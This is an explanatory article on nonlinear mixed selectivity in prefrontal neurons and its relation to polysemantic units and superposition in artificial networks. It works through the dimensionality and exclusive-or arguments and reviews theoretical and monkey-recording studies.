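# Nonlinear mixed selectivity in prefrontal neurons and polysemantic units in artificial networks

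## What it means for a neuron to respond to a mixture

A neuron has mixed selectivity when it responds to several aspects of a situation at once, such as the picture an animal has just seen and the rule it is following. Neurophysiologists have reported mixed selectivity in many parts of the brain, especially the prefrontal cortex, where many cells respond to combinations of things with no obvious common theme. Units in artificial neural networks often respond in much the same way. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, call such units polysemantic and have often treated them as an obstacle. Many neuroscientists, by contrast, have come to see mixing as a source of the brain's flexibility.

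The prefrontal cortex, which lies behind the forehead, supports processes including executive functions (the control of behaviour by goals), attention, decision-making and working memory, according to *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes*. The hippocampus, a folded structure deep in the temporal lobe, supports memory and navigation. Its cells also mix variables. *Mixed selectivity* (Tye, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes hippocampal neurons that respond jointly to a freely exploring animal's position, head direction and speed.

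To record from a single neuron, an experimenter lowers a fine electrode into the brain until its tip is close enough to pick up the cell's spikes, the brief electrical pulses neurons use to signal. Counting spikes in a time window gives a firing rate, and averaging over repeated trials removes some of the noise. Because the procedure is invasive, work on nonlinear mixing has relied largely on non-human primates and on patients with electrodes implanted ahead of surgery (Taylor and Xu, 2024, *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category*).

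Early recordings encouraged physiologists to look for a single function in each neuron. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the primary visual cortex that responded to simple features of an image, and physiologists came to define a neuron's function by its receptive field, the particular feature of the world that activates it. *Why neurons mix* (Fusi, Miller and Rigotti, 2016) compares this older view to the gears of a clock. The view fitted higher areas of the cortex poorly. Training a monkey on one demanding task engages roughly 40% of randomly sampled prefrontal neurons, so if each neuron had only one function, two or three tasks would use up the region, unless they shared specialized neurons, as tasks with common pictures or movements could. *Limber Neurons for a Nimble Mind* (Miller and Fusi, 2013) recounts that experimenters had for years found "weird" neurons that they could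 not match to a single message. The suggestion that these cells mattered met resistance, and a critic at a major meeting accused one of the scientists behind *Mixed selectivity* of turning the cortex into a bowl of porridge.

### Pure, linear mixed and nonlinear mixed selectivity

A task variable is an aspect of an experiment that can take different values, such as which object the animal saw or which rule applies. A condition is one combination of values of all the task variables. Two variables with two values each make four conditions. The table gives invented firing rates, in spikes per second, for three neurons in each condition.

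| Type of selectivity | Object A, rule 1 | Object B, rule 1 | Object A, rule 2 | Object B, rule 2 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Linear mixed | 2 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Nonlinear mixed | 2 | 6 | 5 | 1 | −8 |

A neuron with pure selectivity depends on only one task variable. In the top row, changing from object A to object B adds 4 spikes per second, and changing the rule has no effect. A neuron with linear mixed selectivity has a response that is the sum of separate responses to two or more variables. In the middle row, changing the object adds 4 and changing the rule adds 3, so changing both adds 7 and raises the rate from 2 to 9. With nonlinear mixed selectivity, the response to a combination differs from any such sum. The neuron in the bottom row has the same first three rates as the one in the middle row, so a linear sum would give 9 in the last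 condition, but the neuron fires at 1.

The last column puts a number on the discrepancy. It takes the rate for object B under rule 2, subtracts the rates for the two conditions in which only one variable has changed, and adds back the starting rate: 1 − 6 − 5 + 2 = −8. In a regression the same number appears as a coefficient. Let *x* be 0 for object A and 1 for object B, let *y* be 0 for rule 1 and 1 for rule 2, and write the firing rate as

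*r* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x* + *b*₂*y* + *b*₃*xy*.

Both mixed neurons have *b*₀ = 2, *b*₁ = 4 and *b*₂ = 3. They differ only in *b*₃, the interaction term, which is 0 for the linear neuron and −8 for the nonlinear one. Real firing rates vary from trial to trial, so an estimate of *b*₃ is almost never exactly zero. Researchers therefore test whether it is further from zero than that variation would explain. An analysis of variance with an interaction effect tests the same thing. Tye and colleagues also require the interaction term to improve predictions of the neuron's rate on trials left out of the fit.

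Neurons with very different response patterns can show a significant interaction. A neuron with rates 2, 2, 2 and 9 fires strongly for a single combination, like the hypothetical "grandmother cell", and Taylor and Xu count such cells as one form of nonlinear mixing, alongside the seemingly random profiles of prefrontal neurons. Rates of 2, 6, 5 and 15 also show an interaction, because the object multiplies the rate by 3 and the rule multiplies it by 2.5. Physiologists knew of multiplicative responses long before the term "mixed selectivity" was used. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* (Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues, 2022) notes that they called these responses gain fields. The classic example is a parietal neuron whose visual response depends on where the eyes point. Researchers also disagree about how common nonlinear mixing is, and *More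 Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* reports only limited amounts in both areas it compares.

All these labels depend on which variables the experimenter has chosen. Tye and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds to both written and spoken praise. The neuron has mixed selectivity if the two kinds of praise are treated as separate variables, but pure selectivity if the variable is total praise. Vaccari and colleagues warn that some neurons may appear pure only because they haven't been tested on enough variables. Conversely, *Persistent Activity During Working Memory From Front to Back* raises the possibility that prefrontal responses that look mixed encode undiscovered latent variables.

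### Activity space and the linear readout

The argument that mixing is useful is geometrical and concerns populations of neurons. Activity space has one axis per neuron, so each pattern of population activity is a point. A population might consist of three neurons: the pure object neuron from the table, a pure rule neuron that fires at 1 under rule 1 and at 4 under rule 2, and a third neuron. The four conditions then give four points in a three-dimensional space. If the third neuron is the linear mixed one, its rate always equals the sum of the other two rates minus 1, so the four points lie on a plane. If it is the nonlinear one, three of the points stay where they were and the fourth moves from 9 to 1 along the third neuron's axis, which takes it off the plane and makes the four points the corners of a tetrahedron.

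Dimensionality is the smallest number of axes needed to locate the activity patterns of all conditions. It is 2 for the flat arrangement and 3 for the tetrahedron, the maximum for four points. Fusi and colleagues add a dimension for the points' offset from the origin, so their maximum equals the number of conditions. Noise is a more serious complication because it pushes measured points off any plane they would otherwise lie on. Dimensionality in a real recording is therefore always an estimate that depends on the method.

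A linear readout is a downstream unit that takes a weighted sum of activities and compares it with a threshold. Geometrically, it places a flat boundary in activity space and responds to the points on one side. Real neurons can do more, but Fusi and colleagues use the linear readout as a conservative test, reasoning that the brain can also extract any information that such a simple unit can. The readout must perform a dichotomy, a division of the conditions into two groups. Four conditions allow seven dichotomies. A readout can perform all seven on the tetrahedron but only six on the flat arrangement. The exception is the exclusive-or problem, in which the readout must respond to A with rule 1 and to B with rule 2 but to neither of the other pairings.

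### Where the term came from

The idea of mixed selectivity predates the term. According to Tye and colleagues, Frank Rosenblatt was probably the first to see the importance of mixing. His perceptron, an early learning network described in his 1962 book, had an intermediate layer of units with random connections to the inputs. A simple readout needed the mixtures formed in that layer to classify the inputs. In 1971, David Marr wrote about recoding patterns of activity that were too similar to tell apart. On the experimental side, John Duncan and Earl Miller proposed "adaptive coding" in 2002, in which prefrontal neurons change what they respond to as the task changes.

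The term "mixed selectivity" was in use by 2010, though Vaccari and colleagues trace it to *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013), which analysed recordings from monkey prefrontal cortex. In *Internal Representation of Task Rules by Recurrent Dynamics* (2010), Rigotti, Ben Dayan Rubin and colleagues modelled a network that holds a rule as a stable pattern of activity. They found that its neurons had to be selective for combinations of stimuli and inner states, which they called mixed selectivity, and showed that random connections produce it easily. Tye and colleagues, two of whom worked on the 2010 model, go further, calling mixing "almost unavoidable" in any network whose units sum different signals and pass the sum through a nonlinear function. They find its computational role less obvious.

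### Features, polysemantic units and superposition

Researchers studying artificial networks made a similar observation, but they describe it in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in activity space. Features are hard to define more precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They use the last and admit that it is slightly circular.

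A polysemantic unit is an artificial neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated features, and a monosemantic unit responds to one. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the notion to earlier work on "multifaceted" neurons, which respond to many types of feature, and credits a 2017 article, *Feature Visualization*, with helping to popularize it. Whether a unit counts as polysemantic depends on which features are considered unrelated. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) specifies that the concepts appear unrelated from a human perspective. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to cats and dogs, which is monosemantic at the level of mammals and polysemantic at the level of species.

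Superposition is the representation of more features than there are dimensions, along overlapping directions. A space with 100 dimensions can hold only 100 directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. The overlap causes interference, which is error in reading one feature due to other active features. When each feature is rarely active, two overlapping features seldom occur together, so interference stays low. In one small network trained by Elhage and colleagues, five features shared two dimensions once each feature was absent 90% of the time, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Polysemanticity is an observation about units, and superposition is one explanation of it, a distinction emphasized in the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*.

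Polysemantic units make it harder to understand a network by finding out what each neuron responds to, following the connections, and reading off the algorithm. For example, one image-model neuron in a public gallery of polysemantic neurons responds to both poetry and dice. Its activity alone does not reveal which of them is present, and an account of what it passes on to later neurons must keep track of both. This approach often fails. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have the language model GPT-4 write short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in the smaller model GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of them, under 2%. Some of that shortfall may be due to the explanations, since a neuron can have a single meaning that is hard to state briefly.

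### Three senses of "functional"

Mixing is useful in brains. Polysemantic units may likewise be functional, or they may reflect a failure to disentangle, or separate, the factors that explain the data. Calling mixing "functional" can mean that it is useful, selected or harmless, and these claims differ in strength. Mixing is useful to a task if removing it, while changing nothing else, lowers performance. It is selected if learning produced it because it was useful, so that training without that benefit would have left the units less mixed. It is harmless if the network performs as well with it as without it.

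Mixed selectivity can be widespread in a network, and the readout can depend on it, even if learning did not produce it. A reservoir is a recurrent network with random, fixed internal connections, in which only the readout learns. In the simulations of *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex*, 99.9% of 1,000 reservoir neurons showed a significant interaction between task variables, although learning had not shaped the connections among them. Random mixing can still serve a task well. The 2010 model of Rigotti and colleagues needed on average only three times as many randomly connected neurons as a network designed for the task.

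Linear mixing rotates the arrangement of points in activity space without changing its shape, so a linear readout can do exactly as much with mixed neurons as with pure ones. Tye and colleagues note one disadvantage, that mixed neurons use more energy than pure ones when activity cannot fall below zero. Elhage and colleagues similarly point out that in artificial networks, every neuron can help represent every input without any loss to a linear readout, as long as the feature directions stay at right angles.

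Polysemantic units can also arise by accident. *Incidental polysemanticity* studies a small network that receives one feature at a time. A penalty on activity makes the units compete to represent each feature. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) summarizes a mathematical result showing that random starting weights make some features share a neuron even when there are more neurons than features. Elhage and colleagues, however, suspect that superposition is hard to remove because it is very useful to the network.

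Findings from brains apply to artificial networks only to the extent that the two kinds of mixing are alike. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated properties, from mixed neurons, which respond to combinations of task variables. The neuroscientists' argument depends on the interaction term, the part of a neuron's response that is not a sum of separate responses to each variable, because such a sum adds no dimensions. A unit that responds to poetry and to dice might respond to a picture of both with the sum of its two separate responses, in which case the argument may not apply to it.

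## What nonlinear mixing gains and costs in theory

The exclusive-or problem is the smallest case in which nonlinear mixing makes a difference. Suppose neuron *a* fires at 0 for object A and at 1 for object B, and neuron *b* fires at 0 under rule 1 and at 1 under rule 2, in arbitrary units. Both neurons are pure, and the four conditions fall on the corners of a square: (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A readout can respond or stay silent in each condition, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible response patterns. Fourteen come from the seven dichotomies, because the readout can respond to either group in each. The other two are trivial patterns in which it responds to every condition or to none.

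A linear readout of *a* and *b* can produce 14 of these patterns. It responds to object B under either rule if *a* has a weight of 1, *b* has a weight of 0 and the threshold is 0.5. If both neurons have a weight of 1 and the threshold is 1.5, it responds to object B only under rule 2. It can't produce exclusive-or, which requires a response when exactly one of the two neurons is active, or its reverse.

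The proof uses the readout's weights, *u* and *v*, and its threshold, *t*. The readout is silent at (0, 0) only if *t* is at least 0. It responds at (1, 0) and (0, 1) only if *u* and *v* each exceed *t*. But *u* + *v* then exceeds 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the readout also responds at (1, 1), where it should be silent. Reversing the signs gives the proof for the other pattern.

Animals meet this problem whenever the correct response to a stimulus depends on the context. *Inter-synaptic learning of combination rules in a cortical network model* describes exclusive-or as common to many contextual rules. For example, one stimulus may call for a left turn in the first context and a right turn in the second, while another stimulus calls for the opposite. Neither the stimulus nor the context alone then predicts the turn.

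A third neuron solves the problem if its firing rate is *ab*, the product of the other two rates. This neuron is active only for object B under rule 2. The readout weights *a* and *b* by 1 and the new neuron by −2, and it responds when the sum exceeds 0.5.

| Condition | *a* | *b* | *ab* | *a* + *b* − 2*ab* | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object A, rule 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Object B, rule 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
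| Object A, rule 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Object B, rule 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

The same three neurons support all 16 patterns. Write *y*₀₀, *y*₁₀, *y*₀₁ and *y*₁₁ for the desired outputs in the four conditions, each 0 or 1. The weighted sum

*y*₀₀ + (*y*₁₀ − *y*₀₀)*a* + (*y*₀₁ − *y*₀₀)*b* + (*y*₁₁ − *y*₁₀ − *y*₀₁ + *y*₀₀)*ab*

equals the desired output in every condition, and a threshold of 0.5 does the rest. (The constant *y*₀₀ only shifts the threshold.) The added neuron doesn't have to compute an exact product. Any neuron with a nonzero interaction term moves one corner of the square off the plane of the other three.

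### Linear mixing adds no dimensions

If two linear mixed neurons, *m*₁ = *a* + *b* and *m*₂ = *b* − *a*, replace the two pure ones, the four conditions move to (0, 0), (1, −1), (1, 1) and (2, 0), the corners of a larger square turned by 45 degrees. (Adding a baseline of 1 to *m*₂ would keep its firing rate from going negative and would only shift the square.) Other weights also stretch the arrangement. The neurons 2*a* + *b* and *a* + 2*b* turn the original square into a rhombus, tripling one diagonal and leaving the other unchanged.

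A linear readout of *m*₁ and *m*₂ still cannot compute exclusive-or, because any weighted sum of them is also a weighted sum of *a* and *b*, and the proof above rules out every such sum. The two variables remain readable, because *a* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂)/2 and *b* = (*m*₁ + *m*₂)/2.

Recovering the variables requires at least as many differently weighted neurons as there are variables. The neurons *a* + *b* and 2*a* + 2*b* weight the two variables in the same proportion, so they put all four conditions on a line, with two at the same point. The review *Neural population coding* also illustrates linear mixing with two neurons whose responses to a set of stimuli fall on a line, and notes that decoding the information then requires complex nonlinear operations.

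### Counting the dimensions

The argument extends to any number of variables with any number of values. If every neuron has pure or linear mixed selectivity, the population's activity is a baseline plus a separate contribution from each variable. A variable with *n* values contributes at most *n* − 1 dimensions, because one value can serve as the reference for the others. An additive code for variables with *n*₁, *n*₂ and so on values therefore spans at most 1 + Σ(*nᵢ* − 1) dimensions, where the 1 is the baseline. If neurons include all the interactions between variables, the limit rises to the number of conditions, which is the product of the *nᵢ*.

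| Task variables | Most dimensions, additive code | Most dimensions, all interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 with 2 values each | 3 | 4 |
| 4 with 2 values each | 5 | 16 |
| 3 with 4 values each | 10 | 64 |
| 2 with 10 values each | 19 | 100 |

The counts in the top row are one higher than the 2 and 3 for the plane and the tetrahedron because they include the baseline. For two variables with *k* values each, Fusi and colleagues give 2*k* − 1 dimensions without nonlinear mixing and *k*² with it. They give a slightly looser bound for more variables. Partial mixing falls in between. With four two-valued variables, neurons that combine variables in pairs can raise the total from 5 to 11, and neurons that combine them in threes can raise it to 15. Reaching 16 requires a neuron that combines all four.

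According to Fusi and colleagues, the number of dichotomies that a linear readout can perform grows exponentially with the dimensionality of its inputs.

These figures are upper limits, and a population may fall well short of them. Dimensionality can't exceed the number of neurons, and the neurons must also differ from one another, since a thousand copies of *ab* add only one dimension. The limit also depends on how many conditions evoke distinct responses. Fusi and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a monkey reached for targets at 27 locations. They argue that if the neural responses to three neighbouring directions are nearly identical, the limit is about 9 rather than 27. A simple task therefore produces low-dimensional activity however many neurons the experimenter records.

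Noise can move the corners of the square off their plane, but a readout can't use the extra dimension. A boundary that happens to separate the exclusive-or groups on one set of trials will fail on the next, because the noise will have moved the corners.

### Mixing from random connections

Random wiring can produce nonlinear mixed neurons. Each neuron receives *a* and *b* with random weights and fires at 1 when the weighted sum exceeds a threshold. With weights of 0.7 and 0.6 and a threshold of 1, a neuron fires only when both inputs are active, so its response is *ab*. With weights of 0.8 and −0.5 and a threshold of 0.4, it fires for *a* without *b*, so its response is *a* − *ab*. Weights of 1.2 and 0.1 with a threshold of 0.5 make a pure neuron that follows *a*. The neurons differ because their weights are random. The threshold creates the interaction between *a* and *b*, and without it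 every neuron would be a linear mixture.

In the 2010 model of Rigotti and colleagues, the randomly connected neurons receive input from both the neurons that encode sensory events and the recurrent network that holds the current rule. The number of neurons the model needs grows only linearly with the number of events and inner states. A network with a separate neuron for every pairing would grow much faster, needing 100 such neurons for 10 events and 10 states, and 400 for 20 of each. The linear growth depends on each randomly connected neuron responding to a large proportion of the events.

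In the fruit fly, Kenyon cells receive odour signals from clusters of connections called glomeruli. Fusi and colleagues cite an analysis of this wiring which suggests that random connections may expand dimensionality in the fly's olfactory system. The nonlinearity could also act in the dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs, before the cell body sums those inputs. *Discriminating neural ensemble patterns through dendritic computations in randomly connected feedforward networks* models this process and finds that random connections combined with strongly nonlinear dendrites support selectivity for mixtures of three to four inputs.

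### Discrimination and generalization

A nonlinear random layer makes similar input patterns less similar. This helps with discrimination, which is giving different responses to similar patterns, but it hurts one form of generalization, which is giving the same response to noisy versions of the same stimulus. Barak, Rigotti and Fusi (2013), in *The Sparseness of Mixed Selectivity Neurons Controls the Generalization–Discrimination Trade-Off*, studied randomly connected neurons and found that the balance depends on how sparse their responses are, meaning how small a fraction of the inputs each neuron responds to.

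This effect of sparseness can be calculated for a large population with normally distributed random weights. Suppose two noisy presentations of one stimulus produce weighted sums with a correlation of 0.9 across the neurons. If the thresholds let half of the neurons respond to each presentation, about 86% of the neurons active in one are also active in the other. If only 5% respond, the overlap drops to about 63%. For two different stimuli with a correlation of 0.5, the corresponding overlaps are 67% and 24%. Higher thresholds therefore separate the two stimuli much better, but make the response to a single stimulus less consistent.

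The best level of sparseness depends on the task, as Barak and colleagues found. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body*, a review of the region that contains the fly's Kenyon cells, considers the extreme case in which each odour activates only one cell. The fly has about 2,000 Kenyon cells, so it could encode at most 2,000 odours, and it would miss an odour whenever that odour's cell failed to fire. Natural odours are mixtures of chemicals, so some overlap between responses helps the fly treat similar mixtures alike.

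Mixing can also hurt cross-condition generalization, which is how well a readout trained on some conditions works on others. In the example with *a* and *b*, suppose the mixed neuron fires at *g* instead of 1 when both inputs are active, so that a larger *g* means a stronger interaction. A readout learns to tell object A from object B under rule 2 only, with its boundary halfway between the two points and at right angles to the line joining them. It is then tested under rule 1.

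| Strength of interaction, *g* | Widest gap for exclusive-or | Object readout trained under rule 2, tested under rule 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Works |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | Works |
| 1 | 0.41 | Object B falls exactly on the boundary |
| 2 | 0.58 | Calls both objects A |

The middle column gives the width of the widest possible empty band around a flat boundary separating the exclusive-or groups. A wider band tolerates more noise. At *g* = 0.5 the population can solve exclusive-or, though with little tolerance for noise, and still generalize about the object. At *g* = 2 a readout trained under rule 2 learns to rely on the mixed neuron, which is silent under rule 1. Training under rule 1 and testing under rule 2 works at every *g*, because the mixed neuron is silent during training and the readout learns to use *a* alone.

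High dimensionality also makes it harder to learn from a few examples. Fusi and colleagues describe two neurons that respond to sounds at the left and right ears, and a readout that must report which sound is louder. A boundary fitted to six noisy trials in the full two-dimensional space may be badly tilted and misclassify many later sounds. If an earlier stage first reduces the activity to the difference between the two ears, six trials are enough to place the boundary well. Fusi and colleagues conclude that the brain has to discard irrelevant variation and then expand the factors that remain. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* presents two explicit models of this contrast. The model with random nonlinear mixing has high discriminability and low generalizability. The reverse is true of the model whose neurons have only the minimal selectivity that the task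 requires.

### Fewer errors for the same energy

The case for mixing so far concerns what a linear readout can compute. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, argue that mixing also protects information against noise, even if the brain's decoders are more powerful than a linear readout.

In their model a stimulus has *K* features, such as shape and colour, and each feature takes one of *n* values. A code of order *O* contains one neuron for every combination of values of *O* features. A code of order 1 is pure, with one neuron for red and another for square. In a code of order 2, one neuron might respond only to red squares. The code has C(*K*, *O*) · *n*ᴼ neurons, where C(*K*, *O*) is the number of ways to choose *O* features from *K*. Each stimulus activates C(*K*, *O*) of these neurons. The model adds independent, normally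 distributed noise to each neuron, and a decoder then picks the stimulus most likely to have produced the resulting activity.

Most errors are confusions between stimuli whose activity patterns are closest together, so the smallest distance between patterns largely determines the error rate. Johnston and colleagues measure energy as the sum of the squared firing rates. The squared smallest distance per unit of energy is 2*O*/*K*, so it rises steadily with the amount of mixing. This is because a pure code uses some of its energy on neurons that do not help tell similar stimuli apart. For example, a red square and a blue square both activate the neuron for squares. In a fully mixed code, any two stimuli activate entirely different neurons.

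The effect on errors is large because noise big enough to cause an error becomes rapidly less likely as the distance grows. Johnston and colleagues estimate the error rate as

error rate ≈ *N* · *Q*(SNR · √(*O*/2*K*)).

Here *N* is the number of stimuli at the smallest distance, and *Q*(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *x*. SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio of the whole population, calculated by taking the square root of the population's energy and dividing it by the standard deviation of the noise. The table applies the formulas to three features with five values each, at an SNR of 9.

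| Order of code | Neurons | Active per stimulus | Squared distance per unit energy | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure) | 15 | 3 | 0.67 | 1 in 700 |
| 2 | 75 | 3 | 1.33 | 1 in 820,000 |
| 3 (fully mixed) | 125 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 82 million |

In simulations, higher-order codes made fewer errors at every noise level where performance was between chance and perfect. Results were similar with two kinds of Poisson noise, which more closely resembles the variability of real spike counts.

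Johnston and colleagues point out that the benefit of the fully mixed code comes from its geometry and doesn't depend on its sparseness. The code looks like a population of grandmother cells, which would make it fragile, but its activity can be spread over more neurons. Two neurons that each fire about seven spikes can replace one that fires ten, with the same energy and the same distances between patterns. A rotation of activity space can also spread each stimulus across almost the whole population without moving the patterns any closer together, though Johnston and colleagues concede that it is less clear how a neural circuit would implement this.

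Mixed codes need far more neurons than pure codes. For six features with ten values each, a pure code needs 60 neurons and a fully mixed code needs a million. When Johnston and colleagues fixed the number of available neurons, the best code was the most mixed one that fitted. For a wide range of stimulus sets, mixed codes needed no more neurons than a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains. They then fixed the total energy, counting the energy used to maintain neurons as well as to produce spikes. A mixed code performed best whenever the total energy was at least *n*²*K*², which is 900 in the model's units for three features with ten values each. This comparison is biased towards pure codes, because it lets a few neurons fire with unlimited precision, which real neurons can't do.

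The number of neurons needed grows with *n*ᴼ, so heavy mixing takes more neurons when features need finer distinctions. Johnston and colleagues therefore predict that neurons combine fewer features where the brain represents each one precisely. They see indirect support in the primary visual cortex, whose neurons seem to combine a few finely represented features, and in the prefrontal cortex, whose neurons seem to combine more features with fewer values each. Experimenters have rarely recorded both areas in the same task, so the prediction remains largely untested.

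The advantage also depends on which errors matter. In the fully mixed code, all stimuli are equally far apart, so when the decoder errs, it is as likely to confuse an angle of 90 degrees with 180 as with 100. Fully mixed codes had a higher mean squared error than pure ones at low energy and a lower one at high energy. Neurons that respond to a range of neighbouring values reduce this problem by making errors smaller, though more frequent.

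Noise that enters before the mixing is harder to deal with. If it shifts a feature to a neighbouring value, it affects all of the codes equally. If it can change a feature to any value, some highly mixed codes do worse than less mixed ones. Johnston and colleagues found that mixed codes still performed better in many of these cases because they resist later noise better. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* gives a less favourable result for a random recurrent network. As input noise increased in its simulations, selectivity for combinations disappeared faster than selectivity for single variables, and the network's performance fell along with mixed selectivity.

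Other theoretical studies favour less mixing than Johnston and colleagues do. In those studies the number of neurons is fixed and each neuron responds to a thresholded sum of a random subset of the inputs, so dimensionality peaks at a fairly low order of mixing and then declines. The codes of Johnston and colleagues have a neuron for every combination, and their dimensionality keeps growing with the order. A random network would need many more neurons to cover all the high-order combinations. Johnston and colleagues also acknowledge that fully mixed codes may be hard to learn and to generalize from, and they expect the best codes to be only partly mixed in many cases.

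They looked for mixing that serves only reliability by reanalysing recordings from the lateral intraparietal area, a part of the parietal cortex involved in eye movements. Monkeys sorted moving patterns into two learned categories and, on some trials, made an eye movement unrelated to the category. No useful response depended on the combination, yet 31 of 61 neurons showed nonlinear mixing of category and eye movement, and 40 showed pure selectivity for at least one of them. This fits the theory but is weak evidence that the brain mixes the two for reliability, because networks of nonlinear units tend to mix their inputs whether or not it is useful.

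The evidence would be stronger if mixing changed with the need for it. Johnston and colleagues describe such a case in bats, whose head-direction neurons encode both the horizontal angle and the pitch of the head. More of these neurons show mixed selectivity when a bat manoeuvres quickly and they have little time to signal, and more show pure selectivity during long, steady flights. The researchers who studied the bats calculated that this shift is the best strategy for a population of that size.

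### Recovering the original stimuli

Orhan and Ma (2014), in *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli*, reach a less favourable conclusion about mixing. They found that when neurons average their responses to two stimuli that appear together, a decoder can be severely less accurate at recovering each one. In many visual areas, a neuron's response to two objects is close to a weighted average of its responses to each object alone.

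In Orhan and Ma's main model, each stimulus takes a value on a circle, as a direction of motion does, and each neuron has a preferred value. The neurons form two groups. In the first, a neuron's average response is *w* times its response to stimulus 1 plus (1 − *w*) times its response to stimulus 2, with *w* between 0.5 and 1. The second group reverses the weights. Mixing increases from none at *w* = 1 to complete at *w* = 0.5. The variance of each neuron's response equals its mean, and the noise is correlated between neurons. Orhan and Ma measure accuracy with Fisher information, which sets a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate of the stimuli.

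Going from no mixing to complete mixing always increased that variance more than either halving the neurons' gain (the overall strength of their responses) or doubling the noise variance relative to the mean did. This held even for stimuli on opposite sides of the circle, where mixing is among the least harmful. For some similar stimuli, mixing reduced accuracy by several orders of magnitude. The population's total activity was the same at every level of mixing, so the loss came from the mixing itself. Orhan and Ma suggest that this may explain why attention seems to work mainly by selecting one stimulus over another, rather than by strengthening responses or reducing noise.

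A simplified version of their model, with one neuron per group, shows where the loss comes from. The first neuron responds with *ws*₁ + (1 − *w*)*s*₂ and the second with (1 − *w*)*s*₁ + *ws*₂, plus independent noise. A decoder can solve these two equations for *s*₁ and *s*₂, but as *w* approaches 0.5 the equations become more alike and small noise produces large errors. The variance of the estimate of *s*₁ is (*w*² + (1 − *w*)²)/(2*w* − 1)² times the noise variance. This factor is 1 without mixing, about 1.9 at *w* = 0.8 and 13 at *w* = 0.6. At *w* = 0.5 both neurons' mean responses equal the average of the two stimuli, and no decoder can recover the individual stimuli from it. The full model avoids this complete failure unless the two stimuli coincide, because its neurons have different preferred values.

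This is linear mixing in the sense defined earlier, since each response is a sum of separate responses to the two stimuli. Orhan and Ma caution that their term differs from that of Rigotti and colleagues, because each separate response is a curved function of its stimulus. A strongly nonlinear rule that physiologists had fitted to motion-sensitive neurons also caused large losses, while a rule in which one stimulus divides the response to the other caused much smaller ones. To a first approximation, the loss depends on how similarly small changes in the two stimuli alter the population's activity, a problem similar to interference in superposition.

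Mixing with little or no such overlap does little or no harm to decoding. The earlier neurons *a* + *b* and *b* − *a* both mix their inputs, but changes in *a* and *b* move the population's activity in perpendicular directions, so both variables are as easy to recover as from pure neurons with the same total sensitivity. For the neurons 2*a* + *b* and *a* + 2*b*, the directions are not perpendicular. With only positive weights, Orhan and Ma's linear model can make them perpendicular only by not mixing. When they allowed negative weights, even random mixing performed very well, especially in large populations. In their two-neuron model, some mixing is optimal if the neurons' noise is correlated.

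With positive weights, mixing reduces accuracy more as the number of stimuli grows. Orhan and Ma simulated up to six simultaneous stimuli and found that estimates became less accurate with each increase, even though they kept the number of neurons in each group constant and let the total activity grow. They propose that this may be part of why people perform worse when they have to remember more items. Giving the neurons in a group different weights reduced the loss of accuracy but did not eliminate it.

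These results are compatible with the advantages of nonlinear mixing because classifying combinations and recovering their constituents are different tasks. A neuron that fires at *a* + *b* − 2*ab* solves exclusive-or by itself, but if all four conditions are equally common, objects A and B are equally likely when it is active. The pure pair *a* and *b* identifies both the object and the rule, but no linear readout of the pair can solve exclusive-or. Orhan and Ma note that mixing need not be harmful when the goal is to compute some function of the stimuli, and that linear mixing would be ideal for estimating their weighted average.

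The contrast with Johnston and colleagues, who found that mixing can help even when the decoder has to identify only one feature, stems from the kind of mixing as well as the task. A code with a neuron for every combination keeps the activity patterns of different stimuli far apart, while averaging with positive weights can bring them together. At *w* = 0.5, for example, the average activity is the same whether the first pattern moves left and the second moves up, or the first moves up and the second moves left. Orhan and Ma leave open which codes would best support both accurate recovery of the stimuli and good performance on the tasks an animal faces.

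## Recordings from monkey prefrontal cortex in a memory task

In 2013, Rigotti and colleagues looked for high dimensionality in real neurons by reanalysing recordings that Warden and Miller had described in *Task-Dependent Changes in Short-Term Memory in the Prefrontal Cortex* (2010). Two monkeys had learned to remember two objects and the order in which they appeared. A monkey began each trial by grasping a bar and fixing its gaze on the centre of a screen. One of four objects appeared, followed by a short delay. One of the other three then appeared, followed by a second delay.

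In the recognition task, the monkey then watched a test sequence and released the bar if it matched the remembered one. Otherwise it kept holding the bar until a matching sequence appeared. In the recall task, three objects then appeared together, including the two from that trial, and the monkey had to look at those two in their original order. The tasks alternated in blocks of 100 to 150 trials, so the monkey could know in advance how it would have to use its memory.

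The task variables are the first object (four options), the second object (three) and the type of task (two), which make 24 conditions. Rigotti and colleagues analysed 237 neurons in area 46, part of the lateral prefrontal cortex, and concentrated on the two delays.

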